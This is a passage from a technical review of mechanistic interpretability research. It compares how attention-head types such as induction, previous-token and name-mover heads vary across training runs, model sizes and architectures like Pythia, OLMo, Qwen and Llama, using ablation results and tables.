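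Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds each. Strong attention to the previous token appeared after roughly 2 billion training tokens in every model, slightly earlier in the larger ones. Trott, Chen and colleagues, and Aoyama and colleagues all identified heads by their attention patterns without ablating them. Their results show that the patterns recur, but a model can have a pattern without relying on it.

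### Where the heads sit

A model can keep its behaviour while the heads that produce it change. In Pythia-160M, a head in the fifth layer became a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Late in training, the model's main successor head, which promotes "Friday" after "Thursday", also lost its role just as a head in the last layer took it on. Performance on the tasks stayed stable. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may help explain this, but they didn't test this explanation.

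In a milder test, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* examined a GPT-2-sized model before and after its training continued on a second collection of web text. The same five heads passed the study's cut-off for induction heads both times. The new text was similar to the old, though, and the extra training covered only about half a billion tokens.

Bali and colleagues compared heads between separate training runs. They trained 26 small designs with 2 to 12 layers, running each 12-layer design five times and every other design 50 times. For a head $h$ in run $m$, they looked in the same layer of another run $n$ for the head $j$ with the most similar attention pattern, then averaged over the other runs:

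$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n \neq m} \max_j \, \bar{s}^{\,(n)}_{h,j}$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs and $\bar{s}$ is the similarity of two attention patterns, averaged over 100 prompts, where 1 means identical. In one eight-layer design, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.7 in the fifth. In the deeper designs, the middle layers usually matched worst. Weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, improved the match in these designs without making predictions noticeably worse, so some of the variation comes from how people train models.

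The scores probably make heads look more alike than they are. The formula always takes the best match in the layer, and two heads that attend mostly to the first token score as nearly identical even if their outputs differ. Bali and colleagues also ablated heads and found that poorly matched heads tended to matter more in later layers, but the correlations were small and noisy.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* used ablation to compare runs of an eight-layer model with 51 million parameters. The training text mixed simple stories with a retrieval task, in which the model reads a secret code word and must repeat it when asked. To find the important heads without ablation, the study looked for heads whose output began to vary a lot from one example to another as the model learned the task. In one of the six runs, the four heads it picked were all in the first layer. In the other five, the picks were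 all in the last three layers, and no two runs had the same set.

According to the study, the six runs solve the task with different heads, but its ablation results are less clear-cut in two of them. In the table, run A is the one with the first-layer heads.

| Heads removed | Accuracy in run A | Accuracy in run B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 52.6% |
| The four picked in run A (first layer) | 15.1% | 25.1% |
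| The four picked in run B (last two layers) | 83.8% | 27.3% |
| Random heads from the last two layers | 84.4% | 51.8% |

Run A doesn't need the heads that matter in run B. Even removing all 32 heads in run A's last two layers left its accuracy at 82.6%. But removing the heads that matter in run A from run B did as much damage as removing run B's own.

The study infers that both runs use the same four first-layer heads. That would be unlikely, because the heads in a layer are interchangeable before training and there are 1,820 ways to choose four from 16. It seems more likely that run B needs its first layer in general, and that removing almost any four heads there would hurt performance. The random heads in the table came from the last two layers, so those results don't rule this out. However, the ablations show that two runs can differ in whether they need late heads at all.

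Previous-token heads also appear in different layers in different models. The head that stood out for its extreme attention to the previous token was in the seventh of 12 layers in a GPT-2-sized model, the fourth of 12 in Pythia-160M and the sixth of 24 in Pythia-410M. Trott likewise found that the timing of previous-token heads was much more regular than their position.

### How many heads do the job

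*Spectral Probe-Circuits* counted the heads that gave the induction target at least 50 times as much attention as an even spread would.

| Model | All heads | Induction heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-sized model | 144 | 3 to 6 | 2% to 4% |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 11 | 2.9% |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 3 | 2.3% |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3 | 1.2% |
| OLMoE | 256 | 4 | 1.6% |

The study concludes that the number of heads needed for induction is small and grows more slowly than the total number of heads. The range of models is too narrow to establish this. The model with the most heads has only three times as many as the model with the fewest, and it also has the most induction heads. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters but no more heads than OLMo 1B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has 64 alternative MLPs and uses only eight of them for each token, and its extra parameters are in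 those MLPs.

The number of heads counted also depends on the cut-off. In Pythia 1B, removing the three heads above the cut-off reduced the model's already low accuracy by 94%, but reducing it to zero took 11 heads. In OLMo 1B, removing two heads reduced accuracy by 95%. But *The Communication Map of a Transformer* found that GPT-2 large still copies fairly well without its five strongest induction heads.

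He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, used a different method to count heads in ten training runs of Pythia-160M that differ only in their seed. In pairs of Mary-and-John prompts with different right answers, they replaced some heads' outputs at the last position of one prompt with the same heads' outputs on the other. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if this made the model prefer the other prompt's answer more than 90% of the time.

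All ten runs reached 91% to 99% accuracy on the task, but they differed in how many heads were sufficient for it. One head was sufficient in two runs, four runs needed two heads, and three runs needed three. In the remaining run, no pair was sufficient, and the smallest sufficient set found had five heads. The best single head was enough on 99.4% of prompts in one run but only 23.6% in another.

Part of this variation comes from the threshold. If the best head carries the answer on 91% of prompts, the circuit has one head, but if it does so on 89%, the circuit has at least two. A fall from 99.4% to 23.6% is far too large for the threshold to explain. Circuit size also changed within a single run, where the smallest sufficient set that the search found ranged from one head to five. From step 20,000 to the end of training, that run's accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%, while the share of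 prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

For induction, He and colleagues found no sufficient set with fewer than 12 heads in any of the ten runs. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, removing just two heads from Pythia-160M lowered accuracy from 4.7% to 0.05%. Both results can be true because breaking an answer can take fewer heads than reversing a preference between two answers. Suppose 12 heads each add 1 to the right token's logit, and the next-highest token is 1.5 behind. Removing two heads then makes the model wrong. Now suppose the other prompt's answer starts 12 behind the original one. Each swapped head takes 1 from the original answer and gives 1 to the other, so the other moves ahead only after seven swaps.

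In the Pythia models that Tigges and colleagues studied, larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of heads and MLPs in the circuit was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the task. But they compared only a few model sizes, and circuit sizes often fluctuated during training with no clear pattern.

### How much a model depends on each type

Two models can contain the same types of head but depend on different types. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) mean-ablated four types in three models on the Mary-and-John task. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

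| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Five name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Five subject-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

For comparison, Xu also ablated ten random sets of five heads from the same layers as the name-mover and subject-inhibition heads. Ablating the chosen heads did clearly more damage than ablating random ones for name movers in OLMoE, where the random sets lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points on average, and for subject-inhibition heads in Pythia and OLMo, where they lowered it by 4.4 and 6.6 points. The result for name movers in OLMo is doubtful because the random sets there lowered accuracy by 9.6 points on average, and the drop varied widely between sets.

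Accuracy is a poor measure of OLMoE's choice between the two names. The model ranked "Mary" above "John" on 99.6% of prompts, but on about 41% it ranked some other token, such as a function word, above both. Removing the previous-token heads raised accuracy by 26 points, but this might mean only that names outranked such words more often. Removing the subject-inhibition heads cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95, an effect that accuracy did not show.

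Pythia 1B's gain when Xu ablated its name movers seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues, who found that name movers and copy suppressors performed most of the last step in the same model family. However, Xu selected name movers only by how much they attend to "Mary", while Tigges and colleagues also required evidence that the heads copy the name and help the model. Some of Xu's name movers in Pythia may therefore not copy the name at all. Later heads might also have compensated for the ablation. When Xu removed the name movers and subject-inhibition heads together, Pythia's logit difference fell from 4.00 to −0.47, so at least some of these heads matter as a group.

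Other tasks gave similarly uneven results. When the models had to complete a war's end date with a year later than the start year, ablating the five heads whose attention best fits the task lowered accuracy by 69 points in Pythia, 5 in OLMoE and 1 in OLMo. In OLMoE, previous-token heads mattered most on this and two other tasks. Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models build such skills on previous-token heads. This is just a guess, because the comparison includes only one model of that kind and one training run of each model. Training runs can differ a great deal even with the same architecture, as the ten runs of Pythia-160M do.

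Model families can also differ in how cleanly the types of head separate. Feucht and colleagues found that token copiers and concept copiers separate cleanly in their Llama models but not in Pythia-6.9B. How much a model depends on a type of head can also change with size. In the models Yin and Steinhardt studied, few-shot accuracy depends more on function-vector heads as models grow.

Retrieval heads seem to matter across several languages. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) masked 50 of them and tested mathematics problems in English, Chinese, German and Swahili. In Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 13.1% when retrieval heads were masked, and to 42.0% when random heads were masked. In Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 24.7% to 4.2% with retrieval heads masked and to 13.1% with random heads masked. However, on another test, which asks questions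 about a passage, masking random heads hurt Llama slightly more than masking retrieval heads in Chinese.

### Architecture or size

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, concentrates a skill in very few heads and matters more than a model's size. Venkatesh compares Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, with Pythia models, in which each head has its own keys and values. Heads are ablated one after another, starting with the most important, until a model has lost 80% of its performance. The table shows how many ablations this took.

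| Model | Mary and John | Repeated random tokens | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The counts for Pythia and Qwen don't measure the same thing. Venkatesh notes that ablating a shared key-value head disrupts every head that uses it. In these Qwen models, six or seven heads share each key-value head, so a single ablation can disrupt as many heads as six or seven ablations in Pythia. Ablating a head's own output, as most other studies do, would avoid this problem.

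The single Qwen head may also not be specific to any of these tasks. In the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models, the top head for both names and facts is in the first layer. Other studies have found early heads in Qwen models whose removal harms performance on nearly everything, and Venkatesh's control was a random head from the middle of the network. A test on ordinary text, or with other first-layer heads, would show whether the ablation removed a particular skill or damaged the model generally. The paper also reports the same 97.2% loss of factual accuracy in Qwen2.5-1.5B for removing one shared head and for removing the whole first layer.

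The entry for Pythia-160M on repeated tokens is misleading too. Venkatesh concludes that the model has no working induction heads because its loss is worse than uniform guessing would give. But a model can do worse than uniform guessing on random tokens and still improve greatly when they repeat. The figures in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* imply that Pythia-160M's loss falls from about 24 nats on random tokens to 7.3 when they repeat. Ablating five induction heads removes most of that gain.

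Other ablations don't fit the idea that a skill depends on one or two heads. For example, Qwen2.5-7B could still copy lists of letters without its top induction head. He et al. found a small circuit for recalling capital cities in three models of one family, but its size followed no simple trend. It had two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and three in the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models.

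Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen also differ in their training data and methods, and that isolating the effect of shared keys and values would require training otherwise identical models with and without them. The evidence doesn't yet show that architecture matters more than size, or that grouped-query attention makes circuits smaller.

### The largest models tested

Most ablations of specific head types use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The largest model tested is Llama-3-70B, which uses grouped-query attention. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) ablated its heads during few-shot classification. Ablating previous-token heads reduced average accuracy from 81.1% to 26.9%, and ablating induction heads reduced it to 0.9%. Ablating randomly chosen heads reduced it only to 77.9%.

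An accuracy of 0.9% is far worse than guessing among the permitted labels, so the model must have mostly stopped answering with a label. This fits the earlier evidence from Llama-3-8B that induction heads help a model recognize which answers are possible. It is weaker evidence that they help the model choose the right answer. Some of the removed heads may also have been function-vector heads. Removing random heads as a control did more damage in smaller models, lowering accuracy in Llama-2-7B from 75.1% to 48.2%.

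Lieberum and colleagues studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, in 2023. According to Venkatesh, standard methods for finding circuits worked on it, but the researchers only partly understood what the components they found did. Xu cites the study as evidence that different models use different heads for the same task.

The next table covers experiments that removed or replaced the output of heads, or blocked their attention. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) is one of the exceptions. It ablated induction heads in Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models and measured how strongly the models recalled the next item in a sequence. Ablating induction heads had a larger effect than ablating random heads in 13 of 16 comparisons, but the median difference in probability was only about 0.00004.

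| Head type | Sizes tested | Largest model | Main families | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Under 100 million to 70 billion | Llama-3-70B | GPT-2, Pythia, OPT, OLMo, Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma, InternLM | GPT-2 medium and large still copy without their top five; random heads did as much damage or more in 3 of 16 comparisons |
| Previous-token | 124 million to 70 billion | Llama-3-70B, on few-shot tasks only | GPT-2, Pythia, OLMo, Llama, Gemma | OLMo 1B and OLMoE score higher on the name task without them |
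| Token and concept copiers | 7 to 8 billion | Llama-3-8B | Llama, OLMo, Pythia | The two types overlap in OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B |
| Retrieval | 6 to 34 billion | A Yi model with 34 billion | Llama, Mistral, Yi, Qwen, OLMo | A few random sets do as much damage in Llama-3.1-8B |
| Function-vector | 70 million to 7 billion | Llama-2-7B; closely related heads in Llama-3-70B | GPT-2, Pythia, Llama | No clear advantage over induction heads at 70 million |
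| Name-mover | 124 million to 7 billion | OLMoE, which uses 1 billion per token | GPT-2, Pythia, OLMo | Pythia 1B scores higher without heads chosen by attention alone |
| Negative (copy-suppressing) | 124 million to 2.8 billion | Pythia-2.8B; possibly similar heads in Gemma 3 12B | GPT-2, Pythia | They lower the right name in GPT-2 small but help in Pythia by lowering the wrong one |
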